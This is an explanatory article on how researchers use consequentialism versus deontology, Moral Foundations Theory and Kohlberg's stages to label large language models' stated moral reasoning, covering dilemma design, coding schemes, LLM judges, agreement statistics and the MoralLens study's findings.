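# Using Moral-Psychology Frameworks to Analyse the Stated Ethical Reasoning of Large Language Models

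## The three frameworks and what a chatbot's answer is

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user asks a chatbot a moral question, it usually gives reasons with its answer. Researchers have begun to classify those reasons using frameworks that philosophers and psychologists devised for people. Three are prominent: the distinction between consequentialism and deontology, Moral Foundations Theory, and Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) applied all three to the same chatbots in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*. Classifying an answer this way labels its text. It is harder to determine how much the label reveals about the model, and whether it reveals anything that should be called a value.

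A common test case is the Heinz dilemma, which Kohlberg made famous. Heinz's wife is dying, and an inventor has a drug that could save her. Heinz cannot afford it and must decide whether to steal it. A chatbot might mention that a life matters more than a stolen medicine, that theft is wrong, that a husband has special obligations to his wife and that the inventor's price is unjust, and then conclude that Heinz should steal the drug. The conclusion is the *verdict*. The reasons the model writes, in the answer or in any visible working before it, are its *stated reasoning*, and each distinct reason is a *rationale*.

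Real replies are often more evasive. The chatbots that Neuman and colleagues first tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both released in 2024), tended to begin by saying that a language model has no personal preferences, so the researchers asked for a clear-cut decision and then for the logic behind it. A revised edition of the study covers eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced these too.

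### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on outcomes. The best known is utilitarianism. In the classic version of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks that version into eleven claims, most logically independent, so a philosopher can reject the claim about pleasure, for example, and remain a consequentialist. A consequentialist rationale for Heinz would be: "He should steal the drug, because a death is a far greater loss than a theft."

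Deontology is the family of moral theories in which duties, rights or prohibitions can make an act wrong even when it has the best outcome. In the standard example, called Transplant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. If the choice has no other consequences, simple consequentialism requires the killing and deontology forbids it. A deontological rationale for Heinz would be: "He should not steal the drug, because theft is wrong even when it saves a life."

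A verdict of "steal" or "do not steal" is not enough to identify the framework, because a deontological rationale can support either one. Many deontologists recognise duties that one person owes another because of how they are related, such as a parent's duty to a child. "Heinz owes his wife a protection that he owes to nobody else" is therefore a deontological rationale for stealing.

Both families belong to normative theory. Philosophers developed them to settle what people ought to do, not to classify what people say. Virtue ethics falls outside the dichotomy because it assesses character before choices, so "a compassionate man would take the drug" fits neither family. The boundary between the two is also disputed. Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be recast as a form of consequentialism, for instance by counting each violated right as a bad outcome, and the Stanford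 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on which theories qualify as consequentialist. An answer is hard to label when it cites a rule without giving the reason for it. "People should obey the law" may express a duty, or it may be shorthand for the view that general obedience has the best results.

### Moral Foundations Theory

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed this theory in 2004 to explain why moral codes around the world have so much in common and still differ so widely. They compared morality to taste, since all cultures share the same few kinds of taste receptor but each has its own cuisine. They looked for the moral equivalent of these receptors and settled on five *moral foundations*. They linked each one to a problem that recurred in human evolution. The evolutionary problems below follow the summary in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained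 Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024); the sentences about Heinz are illustrations.

| Foundation | Evolutionary problem | Sample rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | "His wife is suffering, and the drug would help her." |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | "The inventor is exploiting a family that has no other seller." |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive groups | "A husband stands by his own when nobody else will." |
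| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | "The law forbids it, and citizens should respect the law." |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Avoiding disease | "Life is sacred, and putting a price on it defiles it." |

Care and fairness are called the *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the *binding* foundations because they hold groups together.

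In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) call their project descriptive. They want a vocabulary for moralities other than one's own, and they take no position on who is right. They also claim that people reach most moral judgements by quick intuition, and that reasoning comes afterwards, largely for strategic purposes. On this account, even a person's stated reasons are poor evidence of what produced the judgement.

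The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland rejected the claim that the foundations are innate and called the choice of them "contrived", according to the summary by Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. Graham and colleagues answer that by "innate" they mean only "organized in advance of experience", with genes supplying a first draft that culture revises. They also expect the list to change. Haidt had already suggested liberty as a sixth foundation, and the theory's proponents have since divided fairness into equality and proportionality. The dispute about innateness matters little for the study of chatbots, since a sentence can be about loyalty whatever the origin of human loyalty. The number of foundations matters more, because a scheme with five categories has no place for a complaint about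 domination, and a labeller has to force it into one of the five or leave it out.

### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg studied how moral reasoning develops from childhood, building on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He thought it develops mainly through role-taking. As children practise seeing a situation from other people's positions, they come to understand when and why a practice is fair. He distinguished six stages, grouped into three levels. A person's stage depends on the justification they give and its form. Kohlberg regarded the choice itself as less important, and every stage can in principle support either verdict on Heinz. The descriptions here follow *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), and the example sentences are again invented.

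| Level | Stage | What the justification appeals to | Sample rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | "He should not steal, because he would go to prison." |
| Preconventional | 2 | Self-interest and exchange | "He should steal it; he needs her, and she would do the same for him." |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and good relationships | "A good husband would do it, and people would think him heartless otherwise." |
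| Conventional | 4 | Law and social order | "If everyone in need stole, order would collapse, so he must not." |
| Postconventional | 5 | Social contract and individual rights | "Property law rests on common agreement, and nobody would agree to a law that let her die." |
| Postconventional | 6 | Universal principles | "Any person's life outranks any person's property, whoever the patient is." |

Unlike Moral Foundations Theory, Kohlberg's scheme ranks its categories. He thought the later stages were morally better, and that all moral development leads to a single end, justice. The best-known objection came from the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in 1982 that an ethic of care develops alongside the ethic of justice and cannot be derived from it. According to Graham and colleagues, Kohlberg eventually accepted this. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who worked in the Indian city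 of Bhubaneswar, objected that researchers in Kohlberg's tradition had studied only the concerns most elaborated in secular Western societies. They had neglected an ethic of community, built on duty and loyalty, and an ethic of divinity, built on purity and sin. Other critics say Kohlberg ignored intuition and emotion.

These objections also apply to language models. On Kohlberg's scale, an appeal to loyalty or authority belongs at the conventional level unless the speaker derives it from justice. A model that rarely makes such appeals will therefore look mature on that scale, whereas under Moral Foundations Theory it will only appear to draw on a narrow range of concerns.

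### One answer, three labels

The three frameworks can all apply to one answer because each describes a different feature of it. The distinction between consequentialism and deontology concerns whether the argument is based on outcomes or on duties and rights. Moral Foundations Theory concerns the domain of the speaker's worry. Kohlberg's stages concern the structure of the justification, which ranges from a calculation of self-interest to a principle that anyone could accept.

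A chatbot might answer, "Heinz should steal the drug, because one death is worse than one theft, whoever the people are." This answer is consequentialist in form and its domain is care. Its impartiality points to Kohlberg's postconventional level. Another answer might be, "Heinz should steal the drug, because her right to life limits the inventor's right to his property." The verdict and the Kohlberg level are the same, but this answer is deontological in form, and its concern with rights and justice places it in the fairness domain.

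A high score for fairness is not evidence of consequentialism, because Moral Foundations Theory classes rights under fairness, and rights are among the most common deontological grounds. In the January 2025 version of their study, Neuman and colleagues nonetheless associate care and fairness with consequentialism, and loyalty, authority and purity with deontology.

Neither side of the first distinction corresponds to a fixed stage in Kohlberg's scheme. "He would go to prison" appeals to an outcome, and philosophers who define consequentialism broadly enough to include egoism would count it as consequentialist, yet it belongs to Kohlberg's lowest stage. Stage 5 also involves outcomes, since it includes respect for procedures that select laws to maximize welfare. An analyst has to assign each of the three labels from the text itself, because none can be inferred from the other two.

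### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next token better. Meta trained LLaMA 3.1, a 2024 model, on a reported 15 trillion tokens. Text on that scale includes philosophy, scripture and many arguments about right and wrong, as well as discussions of the dilemmas that researchers use as tests. When Neuman and colleagues presented the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, the chatbots identified it by name and referred to the literature on it. A chatbot's fluent answer to a famous dilemma may therefore draw heavily on answers that people have already written.

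The second step is *post-training*, which turns the text predictor into an assistant with a characteristic manner. Meta post-trained LLaMA 3.1 by training it further on example answers, generating several answers and keeping the best, and training it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferable. Neuman and colleagues attribute the models' knowledge to the first step, and their caution and politeness to post-training. They suspect that post-training also explains most of the differences between models, because the texts the models were trained on are probably much alike. This is an inference, since developers disclose little about their training data and the study did not compare any model before and after post-training.

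The answer also depends on the text the model receives with the question. The company that runs a chatbot normally places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's question, and some products also add web search results. An instruction in the system prompt to stay neutral on controversial matters could leave an answer about Heinz without a verdict.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. Tanmay and colleagues set it to zero for their tests in 2023, so that the software would take the most likely token each time. In ordinary use the temperature is higher, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Small differences can grow because the model predicts each token from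 all the text before it, including what it has already written. If a reply opens with "Yes, he should", the reasons that follow will tend to support that answer.

*Chain of thought* reverses the order, with the model writing out step-by-step working before the final answer. The working can then influence the verdict, but it may still leave out the deciding factor. The *faithfulness* of stated reasoning is the degree to which it describes what produced the verdict, and nobody can establish that by reading the reasoning alone.

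### Text, tendency and value

Suppose a chatbot justifies the theft by saying that a death is worse than a theft, and a researcher labels the answer consequentialist. The label may describe only the text. If so, anyone can check it against the definition of consequentialism, and it would be just as correct if a person had written the answer.

The researcher may instead mean that the model has a stable tendency to produce such text. Showing this takes repeated sampling, reworded questions and dilemmas that the model is unlikely to have met in training, because one answer is not enough. The result is a *moral profile*, which is the distribution of labels or scores that a model's many answers receive under a framework. A profile applies to a particular version of a model under particular conditions. Neuman and colleagues write of "conditional discursive tendencies" and warn that updates, system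 prompts, retrieval and safety procedures may all change a model's behaviour.

The strongest interpretation of a chatbot's answer is that the model has a value that guides its conduct. Philosophers disagree about what having a value involves, but on any ordinary understanding, the value should affect what the model does even when nobody has asked for moral reasons. Consistently writing consequentialist prose does not guarantee this. An actor in a long-running play expresses the same convictions every night without holding them, and Neuman and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's description of chatbot conversation as role play. They also ask whether models that place themselves at Kohlberg's higher stages reason at a more advanced level or are just better at putting abstract principles into words. Their data fit either possibility because they consist only of what the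 models wrote.

They suggest looking inside the model for evidence that could distinguish the two. Researchers would locate the internal features associated with harm, alter them and see whether the verdict changes. If it did, that would be some evidence that the stated concern about harm played a part in the decision. If the verdict stayed the same and the answer still cited harm, the rationale would look more like a familiar script that the model had completed.

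## How an answer is turned into a label

To build a moral profile, researchers choose a question and get a model to answer it. They decide how much text each label will cover, write a codebook that defines the labels, and have people or software apply it. Then they check whether different coders agree, and combine the labels into a distribution or a score. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, with 425,600 answers to 640 dilemmas. A different choice at almost any step can change the profile, even when the model stays the same.

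### Choosing the question

A model may answer a famous dilemma by repeating what people have already written about it. This risk is greatest when the prompt gives only the dilemma's name. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicates an earlier experiment whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked for a yes or no without describing the scene. The replication adds a version that states who is on each track, in case the name alone triggers a default answer fixed in training.

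A stronger test keeps a dilemma's structure but changes its setting. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a framework for giving psychological tests to language models, includes a trolley decision retold as an airplane crash. If a model's choice changes with the setting, its original answer probably depended on the familiar wording. An unchanged choice is harder to interpret, because a model trained on hundreds of trolley discussions may match the pattern in any setting.

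Researchers can also write new dilemmas. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) studied chatbots playing the role of teachers and wrote 88 dilemmas about school life, including conflicts between a pupil's confidentiality and school rules. They used a language model to expand seed cases and had experts review the results. Even a large set of new dilemmas can still be familiar to a model. Samway and colleagues generated their 640 by varying the number, age, gender, social status and fitness of people in the path of a self-driving car, a format taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that went viral and collected more than 40 million human judgements.

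### Three kinds of data

The quickest method is to ask the model to apply a framework to itself. Neuman and colleagues had each model rank the five moral foundations and estimate the percentage of its difficult moral decisions that fell at each Kohlberg stage. The answers show how a model describes itself in terms a researcher supplies. The percentages cannot be counts, because a chatbot normally has no record of its decisions in other conversations. The answers may also flatter the model, and checking them requires some other kind of data.

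A second method is to give the model a questionnaire designed for people. The model rates statements or considerations on a fixed scale, and a formula turns the ratings into scores, so no coder has to interpret the answers. Human results are often available for comparison. The Defining Issues Test, which Tanmay and colleagues gave to models in 2023, asks respondents to rate how important different considerations are to a dilemma. But recognising a good reason on a list is easier than thinking of one. Jiang and colleagues, who used rating scales to measure personality, add that such scales may draw socially desirable answers from models. They reversed the scores of negatively worded items, which helps detect a model that agrees with everything but not one that consistently picks the admirable answer.

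*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses a method similar to the questionnaire. Human annotators and models filled in the same form, with one field for the judgement and another for a rationale chosen from a list. Their answers can therefore be compared directly, but neither group could give a reason that wasn't on the list.

The third method is to let the model answer in its own words and have a coder label the text. Only free text shows which considerations a model raises without being offered them. Omissions are harder to interpret. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reanalysed MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. On 100 cases, open-ended answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68% and 72% against the philosophers' lists. When asked to write lists of their own,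 the same models captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. For the small model LLaMA 3.2 3B, the figure rose from 54% to 81%. A long list has more chances to match than an essay does, so the comparison may overstate what the models can do. Still, it shows that a consideration missing from an answer may be one that the model would produce if asked differently.

### Forced choices, refusals and repeated samples

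Open answers often end without a verdict, so many researchers force a choice. Samway and colleagues told models to write out their reasoning and then respond with only "A" or "B". When they asked for the decision first, models still put the reasoning first if its heading was "Scratchpad", so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning". The order of the options can also affect the choice, and they checked for this by presenting each pair in both orders.

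A forced choice can also misrepresent the reasoning given with it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compares human coding with a simple rule that uses only the model's final choice to agree or disagree. The rule counted 102 answers as endorsing an action. Human coders put 39 of them in another category, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed the action.

Some models still decline to choose. Samway and colleagues repeated the question up to ten times until they got a usable answer. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, and many apparent refusals were formatting mistakes. Neuman and colleagues instead recorded a refusal if a model still declined when pressed. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in both of their trolley cases but judged Heinz's theft justified.

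Retrying until the model answers and counting refusals as a category can produce very different profiles. If a model refuses half the time and otherwise gives consequentialist reasons, its profile is 100% consequentialist under the first policy and 50% under the second. The 100% figure describes only the answers the model gives, while the 50% figure describes what a user would get on a first attempt. A reader needs the refusal rate to tell them apart.

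A single sample can also mislead because answers vary between runs. Samway and colleagues took five samples from most models at a temperature of 1.0. Jiang and colleagues ran their main dilemma test at temperature zero, which shows the model's most likely answer but not how likely the alternatives were. For their questionnaires, they repeated each item ten times and kept the most common rating, so a model that gave a 5 six times and a 2 four times would receive a 5. The trolley replication ran its original prompt 1,000 times in each condition. This measures the response to one wording very precisely but not the response to other wordings, so the replication also tests variants.

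### The unit and the codebook

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Theft is wrong, but her death would be worse, so Heinz should steal the drug." A coder who labels the whole answer will probably call it consequentialist, while one who labels each rationale separately will record one deontological rationale and one consequentialist one. Software can separate sentences more easily than rationales, but this sentence contains two rationales, and a single rationale may run across several sentences.

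Researchers have labelled units of different sizes. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, assigned one main Kohlberg stage to each answer, with a secondary stage for borderline cases. Samway and colleagues allowed several rationales per answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each piece of reasoning into four steps and scores every step against five ethical frameworks. Scoring by step can show that a model starts from a duty and ends with a calculation, which a single label for the whole answer would hide.

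The codebook defines the criteria for each label. Samway and colleagues read about 100 answers, identified 16 recurring rationales, assigned each to consequentialism or deontology, and added "Other" for the remainder. A codebook built this way fits the answers well, but someone still has to decide which theory each rationale belongs to. Jiang and colleagues worked from theory, with coders identifying one of Kohlberg's six stages and converting it to one of his three levels. When uncertain, the coders chose the dominant reasoning. Allowing only one label makes coders easier to compare but discards the secondary reasons.

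The wording of the criteria also affects the score. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists in MoReBench broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, with no change to the answers.

### Who assigns the labels

Trained people can follow an argument and notice irony, hedging or a reason that the writer mentions only to reject, but they are slow and expensive. Jiang and colleagues had each response labelled by nine experts, who all had doctorates or were studying for them, and took the majority vote. With 14 models, 88 dilemmas and two languages, this required more than 22,000 judgements. A majority vote also hides disagreement that may be reasonable. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* uses the majority label from three annotators per item as a practical point of comparison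 and does not claim that it is morally correct.

The cheapest way to label an answer is with a word list. Software counts the words associated with each category, such as "harm" and "betray" in dictionaries for the moral foundations. Anyone can inspect the list and reproduce the count exactly. But a simple count would treat "Loyalty has no bearing on this case" as an appeal to loyalty, and it cannot easily separate consequentialism from deontology, because words about lives, harm and death appear in both kinds of argument.

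A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It can use context that a word list ignores, but it also learns the labellers' mistakes, and it may do badly on text unlike its examples. For example, a classifier trained on short social-media posts may mislabel a chatbot's balanced four-paragraph answer.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives the codebook and an answer in its prompt and returns the labels. Samway and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made it practical to label hundreds of thousands of answers. A judge needs no training examples, and a researcher can revise the codebook in minutes. However, a judge can merge categories that the codebook separates. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* tested whether a judge could replace human coders and found that it merged the categories for different kinds of abstention. A newer judge, GPT-5 mini,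 reduced the whole scheme to two categories, so the study relied on human labels.

### When the judge resembles the model

An LLM judge may have had similar post-training to the model it is judging. If developers reward answers that mention dignity, rights and universal principles, both models will have learned to associate that language with a good moral answer. The judge may then label the other model's use of that language postconventional without checking whether the argument has the structure Kohlberg described. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own study.

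Research on judges that grade quality shows that this concern is realistic. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to answers from their own model families, though Llama and Mistral judges did not. A judge might prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and a separate set of reference judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did.

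In the medical study, removing the model's name eliminated only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that judges respond mostly to something in the text. They may be responding to familiarity. A language model can calculate a probability for a passage, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to text to which the judge gives a high probability.

These studies measured preferences between answers, which is a different task from moral labelling. The finding that judges favour their own model family applies most readily to Kohlberg's scheme, where a higher stage counts as better. "Consequentialist" is no better than "deontological", so a judge has no obvious way to favour its family by choosing one label over the other. It could still make the same mistakes as other models in that family, such as treating every mention of numbers as consequentialist.

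Using judges from several developers reduces the effect of family preference. It helps less with habits that most post-training instils, because judges that share a habit will agree on the same wrong labels. Similar average scores are even weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement on individual answers, since two judges can reach the same average while labelling individual answers differently. A better check is to compare the judges' labels with human labels for answers from every model in the comparison.

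### Measuring agreement

When human labels are the reference, researchers usually report three measures for a judge. For a given label, a true positive (TP) is an answer that both the judge and the human give the label. A false positive (FP) is an answer that only the judge gives the label, and a false negative (FN) is an answer that only the human gives the label.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

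F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is low when a judge applies a label too freely, and recall is low when the judge misses cases. F1 is high only if both are high.

*Cohen's kappa* compares two coders without treating either as correct, and allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders label the same 100 answers, each calls 86 of them postconventional, and they agree on 90.

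| | Coder B: postconventional | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: postconventional | 81 | 5 | 86 |
| Coder A: other | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

If the coders assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would both choose "postconventional" 0.86 × 0.86 of the time and "other" 0.14 × 0.14 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.76, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.58. If each coder had split the answers evenly between the two labels, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

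The difference comes from the rare label. At least one coder chose "other" for 19 answers, but both coders chose it for only nine of these. If coder A is the reference, coder B's F1 is 0.94 for "postconventional" but 0.64 for "other". A coder who labelled every answer postconventional would agree with coder A 86% of the time and have a kappa of zero. The skew in this example is realistic, since Kasat and colleagues also report 86% of answers at the two postconventional stages.

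Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited dilemmas had changed the intended feature. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was zero. This doesn't show that the raters were poor, because the sample contained almost no failures to test them on. Publishing the full table of labels reveals this problem, and adding more examples of the rare label to the test sample reduces it.

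A judge's kappa should also be compared with the kappa between human annotators. In the same study, human annotators classifying verdicts reached a kappa of 0.588 with each other, while GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.411 with them. The judge did worse than a person, but the gap is smaller than its distance from perfect agreement. For more than two coders, researchers often use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.799 for the nine experts in the teacher study. Kappa is also less stable in small samples. Samway and colleagues calculated the agreement between their two human coders from only eight answers, so changing one label could move kappa considerably.

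A labelling rule can make more errors on some models than on others, which an overall figure doesn't show. The agree/disagree rule in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* had a kappa of 0.60 with human labels overall, but 0.90 for models of Chinese origin, 0.74 for American commercial models and 0.25 for open-source models. If a researcher used that rule to compare the groups, part of any difference between them would come from the rule's errors.

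### Combining labels into a profile

When an answer has several labels, the researcher must decide how much each one counts. Samway and colleagues compared five rules for this. The table applies them to an invented answer with three rationales, of which the most relevant is consequentialist and the other two are deontological.

| Counting rule | Weights in order | Consequentialist share |
|---|---|---|
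| One vote per rationale | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| One vote per answer, divided equally | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% |
| Half to the first, the rest divided | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 50% |
| Weight falls with position | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 55% |
| First rationale only | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |

The first two rules give this answer the same share but differ over a whole set of answers, because the first rule counts an answer with three rationales three times as much as an answer with one. Samway and colleagues chose the fourth rule because they had asked the judge to list rationales in order of relevance. The answers in their study averaged 1.72 rationales each, and all the rules give the same result for an answer with only one rationale.

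Ranked labels can also be averaged. Jiang and colleagues scored the preconventional, conventional and postconventional levels as 1, 2 and 3 and took the mean. This method gives a 2 both to a model whose answers are all conventional and to one whose answers are half preconventional and half postconventional. It also assumes that the two steps between levels are equal, although Kohlberg's scheme only puts the levels in order. Reporting the share of answers at each level avoids both problems.

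## Sorting answers into consequentialist and deontological

Researchers can classify a model as consequentialist or deontological by labelling the reasons it gives, or by ignoring those reasons and examining how its verdicts change across matched dilemmas. The two methods sometimes put the same model in opposite categories, so it matters what each one measures.

### Labelling the reasons

Samway and colleagues applied their labelling scheme, MoralLens, to 85 models released up to spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. In each of the 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it will kill one of two people or groups. The model must choose which to save. Some dilemmas have equal numbers on each side, such as a boy and an elderly man, while others have one person on one side and two or five on the other.

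The scheme divides 16 rationales equally between the two theories:

| Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the greatest number | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save whoever has longest to live | Save the more vulnerable |
| Save whoever will contribute most to society | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save whoever has contributed most in the past | Choose at random |
| Save whoever has most dependents | Follow the law |
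| Save whoever could most inspire others | Prefer the innocent to wrongdoers |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Consider the well-being of animals |
| Save the weaker, so that all may survive | Prefer humans to animals |

The LLM judge reached an F1 of 0.82 against human labels, with a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.859. The human check covered at most 64 answers, all from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with the reasoning written before the decision, so it doesn't show how well the judge labels answers from the other 83 models or explanations written after a decision.

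F1 also counts every wrong label equally. If the judge confuses "most dependents" with "contribute most to society", the balance between the theories stays the same, because both rationales are consequentialist. If it confuses "save the weaker, so that all may survive" with "save the more vulnerable", the answer moves from one theory to the other. A judge with an F1 of 0.82 could therefore measure the balance very accurately or poorly.

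The study's main measure is the difference between the two shares:

CDGAP = consequentialist share of rationales − deontological share of rationales

CDGAP runs from −1, when every rationale is deontological, to +1, when every rationale is consequentialist. Suppose the judge finds only "save the greatest number" in one answer, and in another lists "treat everyone as morally equal" first and "save the greatest number" second. The study gives a first rationale a weight of 1 and a second a weight of 1/2. The consequentialist rationales therefore total 1.5 and the deontological one 1, so their shares are 60% and 40%, and the CDGAP is 0.20.

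The study's separate UTILITY measure scores the models' choices. It applies only to dilemmas with unequal groups and divides the extra lives a model saved by the extra lives it could have saved. A model scores 1 if it always chooses the larger group, 0 if it always chooses the single person, and about 0.5 if it chooses at random.

### Reasons before a decision and after it

Samway and colleagues put the dilemmas to the models in two formats, one asking for the reasoning first and the other asking for the decision first. These are the averages across models:

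| | Reasoning first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| CDGAP, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| CDGAP, age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| CDGAP, gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| CDGAP, social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| CDGAP, fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| UTILITY, all unequal groups | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract says that chains of thought "tend to favor deontological principles". On average, this is true only in comparison with explanations written after a decision. The chains of thought had a CDGAP of 0.052, which means that, leaving aside answers labelled "Other", about 52.6% of the weighted rationales were consequentialist and 47.4% deontological. For the explanations written after a decision, the split was about 61.5% to 38.5%. The slight lean towards consequentialism in the chains of thought would disappear if 2.6% of the total weight moved from the consequentialist column of the taxonomy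 to the deontological one.

The claim is better supported for some models and topics. Five of the six conventional models examined separately had a negative CDGAP when they reasoned first. Dilemmas about gender and social status also drew mostly deontological reasons in that format. Dilemmas about age drew the most consequentialist reasons. Samway and colleagues suggest this may be because people usually discuss age in terms of life expectancy and gender in terms of discrimination. The models' tendency to save the larger group did not differ significantly between these topics, so the topic affected their reasons much more than their choices.

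When models reasoned before choosing, they gave more deontological reasons but saved more lives. The researchers suggest that a model that decides first relies on associations from training, such as those between social status and worth, and then writes a consequentialist justification. They did not test this, and inconsistency could explain part of the difference in choices. Because they presented each pair in both orders, a model that always picks the first option scores about 0.5 on UTILITY, regardless of how much weight it gives to the number of lives saved. In the reasoning-first runs, models that kept the same choice when the order changed scored much higher on UTILITY. Reasoning first may therefore have made some models more consistent without increasing the weight they give to the number of lives saved.

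*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports an effect in people that is in the same direction as the shift in the models' rationales, but the parallel is only partial because the dilemmas differ. The human experiments include norms that forbid or require the act in question, whereas the crash dilemmas offer a choice between two groups of victims, and neither option breaks a rule against killing more clearly than the other.

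### Group size, reasoning models and preference training

Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups were unequal in size. This follows partly from the design, because "save the greatest number" cannot settle a choice between one girl and one elderly woman. Samway and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with their ability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Models with higher scores were more consequentialist about unequal groups and more deontological about equal ones. These trends offset each other when the researchers combined the two kinds of dilemma, so CDGAP had no significant correlation with ability overall.

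Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, gave more consequentialist reasons in five of six comparisons:

| Conventional model → reasoning model | CDGAP | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning mode off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
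| Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.041 for the reasons and 0.043 for the choices). The six pairs are also less independent than they look, since three come from the Qwen family and the other three involve DeepSeek R1 or models based on it. The prompts also differed, because conventional models were told to reason step by step, while reasoning models were asked only for a decision and the judge labelled the reasoning they produced unprompted.

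Samway and colleagues made a more direct comparison using four models with public checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. They tested each model after training on example answers and again after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. CDGAP fell from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B, from 0.04 to −0.10 in OLMo 2 13B and from −0.07 to −0.12 in Tülu 3 70B. It rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in Instella 3B, the smallest model. UTILITY rose in all four. Preference training therefore made the three larger models' reasons more deontological, while their choices saved more people.

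### Whether the rationales belong where MoralLens puts them

CDGAP depends on assigning each rationale to one theory, and several of the assignments are doubtful. "Save the more vulnerable" counts as deontological, although a consequentialist also has reason to help a vulnerable person first if that person stands to lose more or would recover less easily. In one of the study's examples, a model chose two homeless people over two executives partly because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. That reason concerns consequences, but the judge gave the answer four labels, all of them deontological.

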